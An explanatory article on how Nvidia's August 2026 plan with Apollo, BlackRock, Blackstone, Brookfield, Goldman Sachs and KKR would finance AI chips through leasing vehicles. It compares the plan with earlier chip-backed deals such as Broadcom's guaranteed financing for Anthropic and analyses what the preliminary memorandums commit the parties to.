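# How Nvidia's August 2026 compute financing platforms are structured

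## Why AI companies borrow to buy chips

In August 2026 Nvidia, the American company whose chips run most large AI models, announced a plan for outside investors to pay for its customers' equipment. Six financial firms (Apollo, BlackRock, Blackstone, Brookfield, Goldman Sachs and KKR) would raise more than $500 billion from those investors over time. Separate companies created for the purpose would own Nvidia systems and lease them to AI developers and other customers. On some deals Nvidia might cover part of the loss if the equipment was worth less than expected. The agreements were preliminary, and no closed deal had been reported by late November 2026.

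Nvidia reported the six firms, the $500 billion and the preliminary status of the agreements in a press release (Nvidia, 2026), and described its possible share of the losses in a blog post. *Nvidia taps Wall Street for $500 billion funding commitment* (Brush, King and Gillespie, 2026), a Bloomberg article, cites an unnamed person for the account that separate companies would borrow, own the equipment and lease it out.

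### What an AI data centre consists of

An AI data centre is a building, or a campus of buildings, full of computers that train AI models or run them for users. Part of the cost is the site: land, the building, a grid connection or dedicated power plant, transformers, backup generators and cooling equipment. The rest is compute, which means AI chips and the servers, networking and software needed to use them. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations at once. Nvidia sells much more than the chips and describes its compute as a complete platform that includes networking and systems software.

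GPUs are by far the biggest expense in building data centres, according to Brush and colleagues, who give no percentage split between chips, land, power and buildings. They describe a $500 billion data centre hub in Ohio that SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment group SoftBank, is developing. The hub would draw 10 gigawatts, roughly the output of ten large nuclear reactors. Unnamed people told Bloomberg that Nvidia had discussed financing $350 billion of chip purchases by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for the site. It is unclear whether the $500 billion includes this $350 billion, so the chips' share of the total can't be calculated from these figures.

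Chips also age faster than buildings. A building or a substation can serve for decades, while a GPU competes within a few years against newer models that do more work for the same electricity. Lenders can expect a building to outlast its loan, but they want a chip loan repaid while the chips still earn money. Roytburg (2026) writes in *Nvidia found a new way to keep the AI boom funded* that many observers have feared that GPUs lose value fast and will need ever more capital.

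AI companies have to pay for chips around the time of delivery, but the chips bring in income over the following years. A company can cover the gap with its own cash, by selling shares or by borrowing. AI start-ups have sold shares on a very large scale. *Nvidia CFO says about half of its data center business comes from* (Estrada, 2026) reported that Colette Kress, then Nvidia's chief financial officer, told investors in August that venture capital funding in AI had exceeded $400 billion in the first half of 2026 and that roughly 70% of such funding goes on compute. That would be about $280 billion for compute in half a year. But selling new shares reduces the existing owners' stake in the company, and shareholders, who are paid last if it fails, expect a higher return than lenders do. Borrowing leaves the owners' stake intact and costs less if lenders trust the company.

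### The financial terms

The table below defines the terms needed to understand the rest of the subject. The examples all come from one imaginary deal, in which a newly created company buys $1 billion of servers and leases them to an AI lab (a company that develops AI models).

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Debt | Money that the borrower must repay with interest, whatever its profits | The new company borrows $800 million at 8% and owes $64 million of interest in the first year |
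| Equity | Money that investors give for a share of ownership, with no promise of repayment | Investors put in the other $200 million and keep whatever remains after the lenders have had their due |
| Collateral | Property that lenders may take and sell if the borrower does not pay | The lenders may seize the servers |
| Lease | A contract to use property that someone else owns, in return for regular payments | The AI lab pays $25 million a month for five years |
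| Special-purpose vehicle | A company created to own particular assets and borrow against them, separate from its sponsors' own balance sheets | The new company owns only the servers and the lease, and its lenders have no claim on its founders' other property |
| Private credit | Loans from investment funds and insurers, outside the banks and the public bond markets | An insurer and a loan fund lend the $800 million directly |
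| Investment grade | A credit rating of at least BBB− or Baa3, which signals a low risk of default | An insurer that must hold mostly safe assets can buy the vehicle's debt if it has such a rating |
| Residual value | What equipment can still fetch, by sale or lease, after some years of use or after a customer defaults | The servers sell for $150 million when the lease ends |
| Guarantee | A promise to pay if another party does not, usually up to a limit | A third company promises up to $100 million if the AI lab stops paying |

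Suppose the vehicle repays $160 million of its loan each year and the AI lab collapses after two years. The vehicle still owes $480 million but no longer receives rent. If the servers sell for $400 million, the lenders are $80 million short and the equity owners get nothing from the sale. A $100 million guarantee would cover the lenders' shortfall. Lenders therefore want to know, before they lend, how likely the customer is to keep paying, how much the servers would sell for without that customer, and whether a financially stronger party would cover losses. News reports often call this kind of guarantee a backstop. Nvidia has mentioned a narrower form, residual-value support, which covers part of the loss if the equipment turns out to be worth less than an agreed amount.

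### Who can borrow cheaply

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, which the industry calls hyperscalers, spend the most on data centres. Analysts expect them to spend roughly $800 billion in 2026 and more than $1 trillion in 2027, according to Axios' *Nvidia's plan for Wall Street could add fresh fuel — and risk*. Most of them had large profits from advertising, software or retail before the AI boom. When such a company issues a bond, the whole company owes the money, so the lender has little reason to care what used GPUs would sell for.

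For years these profits also meant the companies hardly needed to borrow. The following figures are from *By the Numbers*, an article in Chief Investment Officer, a trade magazine for institutional investors. The fund manager Vanguard calculated them from Bloomberg data.

| Year | Capital spending by the five companies | Bonds they issued | Their share of US investment-grade bond supply |
|---|---|---|---|
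| 2023 | $154 billion | $17.2 billion | 2% |
| 2024 | $241 billion | $20.1 billion | 2% |
| 2025 | $416 billion | $93.3 billion | 6% |
| 2026 | $777 billion (forecast for the year) | $132 billion (to 31 July) | 11% (to 31 July) |

New bonds equalled about 8% of the five companies' capital spending in 2024 and about 22% in 2025. Borrowing has grown faster than spending because spending has begun to exceed the cash the businesses bring in. Brill (2026), in *Who pays for the AI revolution?*, expects the hyperscalers' free cash flow, the cash left after investment, to reach a low of about minus $200 billion in 2027 and turn positive again by 2029. Brill runs investment-grade credit for North America at the fund manager Invesco, whose portfolios may hold these companies' debt.

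The same article explains why lenders have stayed calm. Hyperscaler debt has risen by $365 billion since the end of 2024, while earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation have risen by $323 billion. The new debt is therefore only slightly more than one year of the added earnings. But this measure makes companies that buy chips look more profitable than they are, because it excludes depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or going out of date.

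Investors charge extra for AI-related debt. In October, AI-related corporate bonds paid about 1.15 percentage points more than US government bonds, while the average American investment-grade bond paid 0.78 points more, according to Reuters figures that 정 (2026) reported in *AI 투자에 美 회사채 발행 역대 최대...올해 1.76조 달러* for the South Korean news site iNews24. On a $10 billion bond, the 0.37-point difference costs the borrower $37 million a year, which is small compared with what these companies spend. Lenders also treat the five companies differently. Brill points to Oracle, whose borrowing costs rose relative to government bonds when its financing needs began to raise questions.

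AI labs and AI clouds are in a weaker position to borrow. An AI cloud, or neocloud, is a company such as CoreWeave that rents out AI computing power. Most of these companies are young and have little or no record of profit. An AI cloud may depend on a handful of customers, and its main property may be its GPUs. A fall in demand for AI computing can therefore undermine the lender's two main protections at the same time, because customers stop paying and used chips lose value. Lenders respond by charging higher interest or lending less. As a hypothetical example, borrowing $10 billion at 9% instead of 5% would add $400 million a year in interest.

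Nvidia wrote in explaining the August plan that access to capital is "uneven" and that many AI companies cannot get finance at the scale or cost they need to build quickly. Nvidia has an interest in saying this because it sells the chips, but others with less at stake describe a similar gap. The Bank of England has observed that weaker borrowers face higher refinancing costs, according to EconoTimes' *AI-Related Debt Issuance Estimate Reaches $599 Billion in 2026* (2026). Analysts told Axios they saw the plan as a way to help smaller data centre companies compete with better-funded rivals.

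Nvidia's sales explain much of its concern. Its data centre revenue was $89 billion in the quarter it reported in August, of which $49 billion came from hyperscalers, Estrada reported. The remaining $40 billion, or 45%, came from other customers, and Kress expected that group to make up roughly half of the business. The group includes government programmes and established industrial companies as well as AI clouds, so not all of it has weak credit. The hyperscalers design their own AI chips, which could displace Nvidia's. Cheaper finance for the other customers would therefore protect the part of the market where Nvidia's position is safest. Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye told Brush and colleagues that the plan in effect made Nvidia's product cheaper without much of a cut in GPU prices. Wang added that it would also make future demand more sensitive to credit conditions, because customers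 who buy on credit stop buying when they can't borrow.

A weak borrower can already get better terms by attaching a stronger company to its deal. A developer with little money of its own can sign a hyperscaler as tenant and borrow against the promised rent. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) summarises the US Federal Reserve's first close study of such arrangements, published in November. At seven large companies (the five hyperscalers, Nvidia and the chip maker Broadcom), the Federal Reserve counted more than $1 trillion of signed leases that had not yet begun. It also counted more than $2 trillion in residual-value guarantees and take-or-pay contracts, under which a customer must pay whether or not it uses the service. These are maximum amounts, not expected losses, and the Federal Reserve warned against comparing them directly with debt.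 The same study found that GPU makers often guarantee the residual value of chips that serve as collateral, according to *美联储重磅报告* (樊, 2026) in the Chinese business outlet Yicai. Nvidia's offer of support in August thus extended a practice that was already common.

### How much AI companies borrowed in 2026

Goldman Sachs estimated that AI-related financing made up nearly a quarter of gross US investment-grade issuance (all new bonds from borrowers with good credit ratings, before subtracting repayments), Roytburg reported in August. According to the Federal Reserve's November study, borrowing for advanced computing accounted for about 31% of investment-grade issuance by nonfinancial companies in 2026, up from less than 6% in 2023, Lichtenberg reported.

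The Federal Reserve's 31% leaves banks and other financial companies out of the total. They issue a large part of all investment-grade bonds, so excluding them makes any AI share look bigger, and the difference between a quarter in August and 31% in November does not measure growth. Vanguard's 11% is lower than both because it covers only five borrowers. Vanguard's share nearly doubled from 2025 to the first seven months of 2026, and the Federal Reserve's rose about fivefold in three years.

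Dollar estimates differ for similar reasons. The Chinese financial site 金融界, in *全球AI相关债务发行今年迄今达5990亿美元 较2025年全年翻倍有余* (2026), put worldwide AI-related debt issuance at $599 billion by 29 November, compared with $226 billion in all of 2025. June was the busiest month, at $115 billion, and November had already reached $80 billion. The Federal Reserve counted more than $680 billion by October, compared with $130 billion in all of 2023. EconoTimes attributes the gap to differences in definitions and coverage. The Federal Reserve's figure includes public bonds and bonds that companies sell to large institutions under Rule 144A, a US rule that exempts the seller from full public registration, but excludes another class of private placements. Neither figure is complete, and the growth of private credit makes a complete count harder to produce.

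Companies with strong credit did most of this borrowing. EconoTimes estimates AI-related investment-grade bonds alone at about $368 billion. By Brill's count, Amazon had issued about $99 billion during the year, Alphabet about $80 billion, and Meta and Oracle $25 billion each, while Microsoft had issued none. The four issuers' total is about $229 billion, excluding any money they raised through special-purpose vehicles.

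The $500 billion that Nvidia and its partners hope to raise is therefore not far below the lower estimate of AI-related debt for the first eleven months of 2026, though the partners have set no deadline for raising it. Much of the money would go to customers whose credit is weaker than Amazon's or Alphabet's. Brill writes that investors are still willing to finance AI infrastructure, but they increasingly want faster repayment, finished sites instead of construction projects, stronger leases and more collateral.

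## Earlier chip-backed deals, from CoreWeave to Broadcom and Anthropic

Lenders accepted AI chips as collateral well before Nvidia announced its plan. At first, AI cloud companies borrowed to buy chips, which they owned and rented out. Special-purpose vehicles then began to buy chips and lease them to AI labs. In June 2026, the chip designer Broadcom guaranteed most of the debt in one such deal.

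### CoreWeave's loans and Nvidia's support

CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia's H100 GPUs as collateral, an early example of chip-backed lending according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia is turning GPUs into capital, but questions exist around sustainability*. CoreWeave's chip-backed loans are also secured by its customer contracts. Payments from those contracts normally repay the loans, and the chips matter only if the loans aren't repaid.

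Suppose an AI cloud buys $1 billion of chips to serve one customer, which has promised to pay $500 million a year for four years. The AI cloud borrows $800 million and pledges the chips and the contract as collateral. While the customer pays, the income covers electricity, interest and repayments, and the lenders don't need to sell anything. If the AI cloud fails but the customer still wants the computing power, the lenders can bring in another operator and keep collecting the payments. They depend on the chips' resale value only if the customer also stops paying.

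CoreWeave disclosed in September 2025 that Nvidia had agreed to buy up to $6.3 billion of cloud capacity that CoreWeave could not sell to others. The commitment runs until April 2032, so it comes to a little under $1 billion a year if spread evenly. Nvidia pays nothing if CoreWeave sells all its capacity to other customers. The agreement is not a guarantee of CoreWeave's debt, because Nvidia would pay CoreWeave rather than its lenders and would get computing power in return. It still helps the lenders, because it sets a minimum for part of the income CoreWeave uses to repay them.

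Nvidia also became the largest customer of Lambda, another AI cloud, through a $1.5 billion deal to rent Lambda's servers, Tom's Hardware reported. It planned to invest as much as $100 billion in OpenAI over several years, much of which OpenAI would spend on Nvidia systems. Critics called these arrangements circular financing, in which a supplier's money or credit helps a customer buy the supplier's own products. Such financing makes it hard to tell how much the customer would have bought without the help.

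Nvidia's rival AMD instead promised OpenAI the right to buy up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each, but OpenAI gets all of them only if it buys six gigawatts of AMD's chips and AMD's share price reaches $600. Tom's Hardware considers this more cautious than Nvidia's approach because OpenAI gets no shares until the first gigawatt is in place. But the shares reward OpenAI for buying chips and do not give it the cash upfront to buy them.

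### The vehicle that leases Nvidia systems to xAI

xAI, Elon Musk's AI lab, was a poor candidate for ordinary borrowing. It was spending about $1 billion a month more than it earned, and a bond it sold in June 2025 paid 12.5% interest, roughly double what established technology companies pay, according to Fintool's *Apollo Deploys $7 Billion to Finance Nvidia GPUs for Musk's xAI* (2026). An AI agent wrote that article, so its figures deserve more caution than the parties' own statements would. xAI also raised $20 billion in January 2026 by selling shares.

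The alternative was for someone else to own the chips. Valor Equity Partners, an investment firm, manages vehicles that buy Nvidia systems, including GB200s, and lease them to xAI. Apollo provided $3.5 billion for the first deal in January 2026 and was close to completing a $3.4 billion loan for a second in February. Valor's investors, including Nvidia, hold the equity. The parties call Nvidia an anchor limited partner, meaning an early and usually large investor that does not run the fund.

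The leases are triple-net, a term from commercial property meaning that the tenant pays the running costs (traditionally taxes, insurance and maintenance) as well as the rent. This makes the vehicle's income predictable, because xAI pays for any rise in repair bills.

Nvidia earns money by selling the systems, and its stake entitles it to part of the rent left after the lenders are paid. Fintool also suggests that Nvidia would profit as GPUs rise in value, but newer models displace GPUs quickly, so the equity owners' return is much more likely to come from rent. If xAI stopped paying, Nvidia and the other equity investors would lose money before Apollo did, but Nvidia's loss would be limited to its investment unless it had made further commitments.

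Bloomberg had earlier described a larger plan, which Tom's Hardware summarised. According to unnamed people, xAI was raising $20 billion for GPUs, including about $12 billion of debt in a special-purpose vehicle and $2 billion of equity from Nvidia. If the vehicle spent the full $20 billion on Nvidia systems, a tenth of Nvidia's revenue from those sales would be its own $2 billion coming back, and outside investors would supply the rest. It is unclear how much of this plan the two Apollo loans carried out, so the amounts can't be added together.

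Days before the second loan neared completion, Musk announced that SpaceX, which he also runs, would acquire xAI, giving the tenant a profitable parent. Fintool puts SpaceX's 2025 profit at about $8 billion and xAI's cash needs at $12 billion a year, so SpaceX's profit would not have covered them. A parent company also does not owe its subsidiary's rent unless it agrees to.

### The June 2026 deal between Broadcom and Anthropic

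Broadcom designs custom AI chips, which it calls XPUs, for companies that want an alternative to Nvidia's GPUs. Its best-known design is Google's tensor processing unit (TPU). On 9 June 2026 Broadcom, Apollo and Blackstone announced the AI XPV Platform, which is meant to finance more than 20 gigawatts of computing capacity through 2028 for AI labs including Anthropic and OpenAI. The first $35 billion would pay for more than one gigawatt for Anthropic, according to Apollo's press release (2026). At a similar cost per gigawatt, the whole programme would come to roughly $700 billion, though the companies gave no total.

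Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI's growth, explains how the deal works in *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026).

1. Anthropic commits to lease the TPU systems for five years.
2. A special-purpose vehicle borrows from investors, led by funds that Apollo manages, on the strength of that commitment.
3. The vehicle buys racks (cabinets of servers with their networking) and leases them to Anthropic.
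4. Anthropic's payments cover the interest and gradually repay the debt.
5. If Anthropic defaults, the racks serve as collateral and Broadcom covers part of any shortfall.

The investors release the money in about 16 stages over a little more than a year as the racks arrive, and Epoch AI expects them to have paid out about $24 billion by summer 2027. The amount lent therefore stays roughly in line with the equipment the lenders could seize.

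The debt comes to $34.5 billion, in three layers with different rights.

| Layer | Amount | Interest | Order of repayment | Broadcom's guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | $6 billion | 1 percentage point above US Treasury yields | Before B | Yes |
| A2 | $24 billion | 5.75% | Before B | Yes |
| B | $4.5 billion | 8.5% | After A1 and A2 | No |

Broadcom's guarantee lowers the interest rate on the A2 debt. The A2 lenders accept 2.75 percentage points less than the B lenders, which saves up to $660 million a year on $24 billion. Epoch AI points out that this difference overstates the guarantee's value, because the A2 lenders also have the right to be repaid first and would charge less than the B lenders even without Broadcom.

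Debt seems to pay for almost the entire purchase, since the loans total $34.5 billion and the announced price is $35 billion. The B lenders therefore bear much of the risk that equity investors bear in the xAI vehicles, because they are the first large group to lose money if Anthropic fails. However, they earn a fixed 8.5% and have no share in any profit beyond that.

Epoch AI concludes from the deal that lack of finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the growth of computing power. Investors were willing to fund a very large purchase for a company with a short record. But Broadcom backed about 87% of the debt, and lenders relied on Anthropic and the racks alone for only $4.5 billion. Anthropic was also growing unusually fast, with annualised revenue rising from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $47 billion by May 2026. The deal is therefore weaker evidence about whether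 smaller AI labs and AI clouds, or customers whose supplier will not share the risk, could raise money.

Other lenders separately financed the buildings that house the racks. Companies set up for five sites have borrowed about $15.2 billion to build data centres with 1.43 gigawatts of capacity for computing equipment. They lease the buildings to Fluidstack, an AI cloud, which supplies the space to Anthropic. Google protects the lenders against part of their losses if Fluidstack stops paying. At the Lake Mariner site, for example, Google can pay the missed rent and take over the lease, or pay a sum that goes towards the debt. In return for this protection, Google received rights to acquire shares in the developer, TeraWulf.

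Lake Mariner's $3.2 billion of debt pays 7.75% interest, more than A2 does, despite Google's support. Epoch AI suggests lenders are charging for possible construction delays and the limits on Google's promise. Fluidstack's initial lease there runs for ten years, twice as long as Anthropic's lease on the racks, which fits the longer life of buildings. Both sets of loans depend on Anthropic, so its failure could lead to claims on Broadcom for the racks and, if Fluidstack then missed its rent, on Google for the buildings.

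### How Broadcom's guarantee works

The June press release did not mention a guarantee. *Inside Broadcom's Bold Move to Boost Demand for Its Chips*, by Campbell and Pau in The Information, noted the omission and called the deal a risky way for Broadcom to increase demand. Broadcom disclosed its commitment in its quarterly filing with the US securities regulator for the period to 3 May 2026. According to the filing, on 8 June Broadcom arranged for an "investor partner" to take over agreements to buy AI racks and to lease the racks to a customer. Broadcom also agreed to back up to $29 billion of the customer's five-year lease obligations. The filing does not name the customer, but the date, the racks and the length of the leases match the Anthropic deal.

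Broadcom's exposure rises as racks go into use and falls as the customer pays. If the customer defaults, Broadcom can take over the lease or have the racks sold, either of which would reduce what it has to pay. Taking over the lease makes sense if Broadcom can find another user for the racks or expects a rushed sale to bring a low price.

If the racks are sold, the guarantee brings the total recovered up to a set share of the lease amount still owed. That share is 85% in the June deal and 72.5% in its October successor. Broadcom subtracts the proceeds of the sale from the guaranteed share and pays the difference. As a formula, with L for the lease amount owed, S for the sale proceeds and g for the guaranteed share:

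Broadcom's payment = g × L − S, or zero if S is larger than g × L.

If 100 is owed and the racks sell for 50, Broadcom pays 85 − 50 = 35 in the first deal and 72.5 − 50 = 22.5 in the second. The table shows other sale prices, again with 100 owed.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays, June deal | Still missing | Broadcom pays, October deal | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85 | 15 | 72.5 | 27.5 |
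| 25 | 60 | 15 | 47.5 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 35 | 15 | 22.5 | 27.5 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 0 | 20 |
| 90 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |

If the used racks sell for less than the guaranteed share, Broadcom covers the difference, so the lenders receive the same total whether the racks sell for 50 or nothing. The junior lenders bear the remaining 15 or 27.5, and recover some of it only if the racks sell for more than the guaranteed share. The senior lenders' main risk is that Broadcom doesn't pay.

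The $29 billion maximum fits this formula, although Broadcom gave no percentage in that filing. If the lease amount equaled the full $34.5 billion of debt, 85% of it would be about $29.3 billion. The actual maximum could be slightly lower because Anthropic starts paying for the first racks before the last ones arrive.

### The $63 billion deal of October 2026

Broadcom and Anthropic used a similar structure on a larger scale four months later. Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley committed to finance a new special-purpose vehicle that will buy Broadcom's chips and networking equipment and lease them to Anthropic, with deliveries starting in 2027. Apollo, which led the June deal, was not among the four. The companies announced the deal in Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026).

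The debt has two layers. First-lien lenders have the first claim on the collateral, and second-lien lenders can claim what is left. The three banks are arranging the first-lien loans. Blackstone alone is providing what the release calls the committed portion of the second-lien loans, so other investors may be able to add more.

This time the parties mentioned Broadcom's role immediately. Broadcom is giving the vehicle "residual value support" equal to the entire first-lien (senior) portion of the debt. The support takes effect when the customer defaults, so for the senior lenders it works much like the guarantee in June, although resale proceeds reduce what Broadcom pays. A Reuters report carried by KSL, *Wall Street banks, Blackstone line up $63 billion*, also called it effectively a significant guarantee.

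Broadcom's maximum liability on the second deal is about $43 billion. Two unnamed people told Reuters that the first-lien debt was about $43.5 billion, or 69% of the total, which is close to that maximum. That would leave about $19.5 billion without Broadcom's protection, compared with $4.5 billion in June.

Broadcom thus guaranteed a smaller share of a larger deal, possibly because lenders had become more comfortable with Anthropic, whose revenue had grown several times over during the year. Broadcom may also have wanted to limit its own risk. The terms do not show which mattered more. Reuters also reported reasons for caution about Anthropic, which filed to go public on the day of the announcement and disclosed steep losses in the filing.

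The two maximums add up to about $72 billion. Broadcom generated $10.5 billion of cash from its operations in the quarter to 3 May, so paying both in full would take nearly seven such quarters. That is an extreme case, because the two exposures should peak at different times and used racks should have some resale value even in a weak market.

However, Broadcom would probably have to pay when its own chip sales were suffering, because Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI computing falls. Broadcom's five largest end customers already account for about 45% of its revenue. The rating agency Moody's regards Broadcom as one of the strongest large technology companies but warned that its risk would rise if it did several such deals within a short period, KSL reported.

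Broadcom accepts this risk because the vehicle pays for the racks when it buys them, so Broadcom doesn't have to wait five years for Anthropic's rent. Broadcom pays something back only if the customer defaults and the racks sell for too little. In the xAI vehicle, Nvidia took its risk by investing cash at the start. A guarantee needs no upfront cash, which makes it easier to repeat on a large scale, but the possible loss is much bigger. Nvidia's August plan uses the same kind of guarantee, with a lower figure of 25%.

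### How the June deal led to Nvidia's plan

The Broadcom deal threatened Nvidia in a part of the market where it had been comparatively safe. AI labs without the hyperscalers' money could now finance more than a gigawatt of a rival's chips, backed by that rival's credit. Anthropic and OpenAI were both named as intended users of the AI XPV Platform. An AI lab choosing between two suppliers would have to compare financing costs as well as chips.

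Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, was "irate" about the deal, people close to the situation told The Wall Street Journal. He had already been discussing a similar programme and thought it was moving too slowly, according to *Wall Street Pledged to Mobilize $500 Billion for Nvidia* (Pitcher, Rudegeair and Gardizy, 2026). He then summoned several Wall Street leaders to California and pressed them to put together a bigger deal quickly.

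This account of Huang's motives comes from unnamed people, but the dates are consistent with it. Nvidia announced its agreements on 10 August, two months after the Broadcom deal. Its target was $500 billion, compared with the $35 billion that Broadcom's partners had raised for Anthropic. According to the newspaper, the June deal made Huang want a larger financing programme sooner, though it did not give him the idea for one. Apollo and Blackstone, which had just financed Broadcom's racks, were among the six firms that signed with Nvidia.

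## What Nvidia and the six firms signed on 10 August 2026

The agreements that Nvidia announced on 10 August are memorandums of understanding, which record what the parties intend and leave the terms to later contracts. So on that day Nvidia and the six firms had a shared plan and a target, but they had no fund or loan, and no customer had signed a lease under the plan.

### The wording of the press release

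Nvidia announced "strategic partnerships to establish independent compute financing platforms". A financing platform here is a standing arrangement between Nvidia and one financial firm to fund many projects on similar terms. Nvidia used the plural, but many headlines made the plan sound like one $500 billion pool. The law firm Paul, Weiss, which is advising Apollo, describes Apollo's partnership as one of six. BlackRock had separate lawyers, according to Latham & Watkins' *Latham Represents BlackRock in Connection With NVIDIA's Partnership With Capital Providers* (2026), but this is weaker evidence of separate partnerships, since each party to a single joint deal would normally have its own lawyers too.

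With six platforms, the terms can differ from firm to firm. An AI lab that Apollo turns down could try KKR, and the firms might offer lower interest rates to compete for the best customers. One platform could also start lending while another never gets beyond its memorandum.

The financial firms would set up the platforms, as Euronews (2026) reported, and raise and pay out the money. Nvidia would supply the equipment. The word "independent" refers mainly to the decision to lend. Nvidia wrote in its blog post that each firm would judge for itself the customer, the demand for computing power, how heavily the equipment would be used, the expected cash flow and the residual value. On that description, Nvidia could not order a partner to finance a customer.

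Nvidia has not explained who would own the platforms or what influence it would have over them. It wrote that they would serve "qualified" AI labs, enterprises and AI clouds, but did not specify who decides which companies qualify. The subtitle of the release also mentions "long-duration usage-linked revenue", a phrase that does not appear in the text below it. It could mean that customers would pay according to how much computing they use, or that Nvidia would receive a share of what the equipment earns, as it can under some of its agreements with AI clouds. The difference would matter to lenders because fixed rent, as in the xAI and Anthropic deals, is easier to borrow against than income that falls when usage falls.

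### What a memorandum of understanding binds

Companies sign memorandums when they agree on an aim but have not settled the terms. The document usually describes the purpose of the deal, its intended size and what each side would contribute. These commercial parts usually do not oblige either side to carry out the deal, so either can withdraw without paying damages.

Some clauses in a preliminary agreement are often binding. They may require the parties to keep information confidential, pay their own costs, and negotiate with no one else for a certain period. Courts in New York and Delaware have also enforced a duty to negotiate in good faith where the agreement's wording showed that the parties had accepted one. But that duty only requires an honest attempt to reach a contract, and doesn't oblige anyone to lend on terms they dislike.

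If a firm signed a typical memorandum with a target of $80 billion and raised nothing because investors weren't interested, Nvidia would have no claim for the missing money. A special-purpose vehicle could sue the firm if it had signed a loan commitment with the vehicle and then refused to lend.

The parties have not published the memorandums, so it is not known which of these clauses they contain. In public statements, the parties have consistently described the partnerships as unfinished. The release ends by stating that the partnerships are subject to final agreements, and Nvidia repeated this condition in its results announcement later in August. In its quarterly report, filed with the US securities regulator on 26 August, Nvidia (2026) warned: "These and other preliminary arrangements may not lead to definitive agreements." The sentence appears under both recent developments and risk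 factors.

The warning shows that the parties still had no final contracts more than two weeks after the announcement. It is not a forecast that the talks would fail, because companies write risk factors cautiously, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Nvidia gave no maximum amount, capacity covered or event that would bring a commitment into force for the six partnerships. It gave all three in the same filing for a commitment it had made, a guarantee of up to $105 billion for the buildings and power at SB Energy's Ohio campus.

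The legal notices at the end of the release are also more cautious than its headline. In the copy that Brookfield published, Nvidia and its partners each added their own notice. KKR's refers to "proposed transactions", while BlackRock's and Blackstone's refer to a "potential strategic partnership". Goldman Sachs went further, listing both the need for such platforms and the ability to create them among expectations that might change materially. Much of this is standard legal text, but the phrases about the partnership are specific to this announcement.

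The release does not call the memorandums non-binding. *NVIDIA Rallies $500 Billion Wall Street Alliance To Fuel AI Expansion* (Lilly, 2026) used that word the next day without giving a source. In November, 金融界's *华尔街承诺为英伟达动员5000亿美元融资，至今尚未投放一分钱* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Wall Street Journal report, gave more detail. It says the memorandums were only a few pages long and set out the financing target, the range of possible customers and the principle that Nvidia would decide project by project whether to offer credit support. It also says that no firm promised to raise any money and that the $500 billion target was not binding.

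This account is second-hand, but it agrees with what the parties published. The contracts for one large equipment loan can run to hundreds of pages, because they have to settle what happens if a delivery is late, a payment is missed or the collateral loses value. A document of a few pages could not have covered this for one deal, let alone a series.

Nvidia had announced an earlier preliminary agreement in September 2025, a letter of intent with OpenAI that covered a planned investment of up to $100 billion and at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. Two months later, Kress told investors that the companies still had not completed a definitive agreement, Fortune (2025) reported. OpenAI had hoped to finish within weeks, but the talks later largely stalled as both sides reconsidered the terms, according to unnamed sources cited by Tom's Hardware. The plan had shrunk, though OpenAI could still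 have received tens of billions of dollars. The August 2026 plan depends less on any one partner, because Nvidia can lose one of the six and continue with the others.

### What the $500 billion counts

Nvidia defines the figure as the total third-party capital that the platforms are designed to mobilise over time. Third-party capital means money from investors other than Nvidia and its customers. Nvidia also said that the figure is not its own revenue, a single fund, or a commitment to a single customer.

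The $500 billion is not Nvidia revenue, because Nvidia earns revenue only when it sells something. Some of the money might pay for other suppliers' equipment or services, or for Nvidia systems that customers would have bought anyway. There is also no $500 billion fund, since each firm would have to find investors for its own platform. The statement about a single customer may have been a response to the reported talks about financing OpenAI's chips for the Ohio site. It rules out reserving the whole amount for one company, but OpenAI could still receive a very large part of it.

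"Mobilise" is a looser word than "lend" or "invest". It can cover money that a firm arranges from others as well as money it manages itself, and the parties have not explained how they would count it. For example, a vehicle might borrow $10 billion for a year and then repay the loan by selling a $10 billion bond. Investors would have supplied $20 billion in total, but the vehicle would have bought only $10 billion of equipment.

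Some of the total may also come from deals already under way. Brush and colleagues reported that executives had indicated many deals in preparation would qualify, and that it was unclear how far the plan went beyond the AI financing Wall Street was already doing. If most of the $500 billion came from such deals, the announcement would have added little to the money available for chips.

How much the $500 billion matters to Nvidia depends on how long "over time" is. At the pace of the quarter to 26 July, Nvidia's data centre customers other than the hyperscalers buy about $161 billion of products a year, so the $500 billion would pay for roughly three years of their purchases. If the platforms took ten years to raise it, they would supply $50 billion a year, less than a third of what those customers already spend.

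Huang originally wanted $1 trillion, according to 金融界. The parties have not said how they arrived at half that amount. Such a round number looks more like a target that they negotiated than the sum of six separate estimates, and the reported absence of any promise to raise money fits this reading. Huang told CNBC that he had approached only these six firms and that none had refused. Refusing would have been unusual if the document committed them to so little. (Huang resigned as chief executive in November but returned less than two weeks later, according to CNA's *Inside the 'war room' that lobbied Donald Trump* (2026).)

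### What the parties did not disclose

An investor or a customer would need to know several more terms to judge the plan. The table compares what the parties said in August with the terms of Broadcom's June deal for Anthropic.

| Term | Nvidia's August announcement | Broadcom's June deal |
|---|---|---|
| Amounts | More than $500 billion in total, with no share for any firm | $34.5 billion of debt in three layers of known size |
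| Timetable | "Over time", with no start or end date | About 16 payments over a little more than a year |
| Interest rates | "Attractive rates" | 5.75% on the largest layer, 8.5% on the riskiest |
| Borrowing limit | Not disclosed | Debt close to the full purchase price |
| Division of losses | Nvidia may support up to 25% of a project; the rest is not disclosed | The B lenders lose money first, and Broadcom protects the others up to a set limit |

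The comparison is somewhat unfair to Nvidia, because Broadcom had a customer and a finished deal, and many of the deal's terms became public only through a later filing and outside research. Nvidia's partners could hardly have given an interest rate for loans to unnamed customers. But they could have published each firm's target or a date by which they expected to reach the total, and they did neither.

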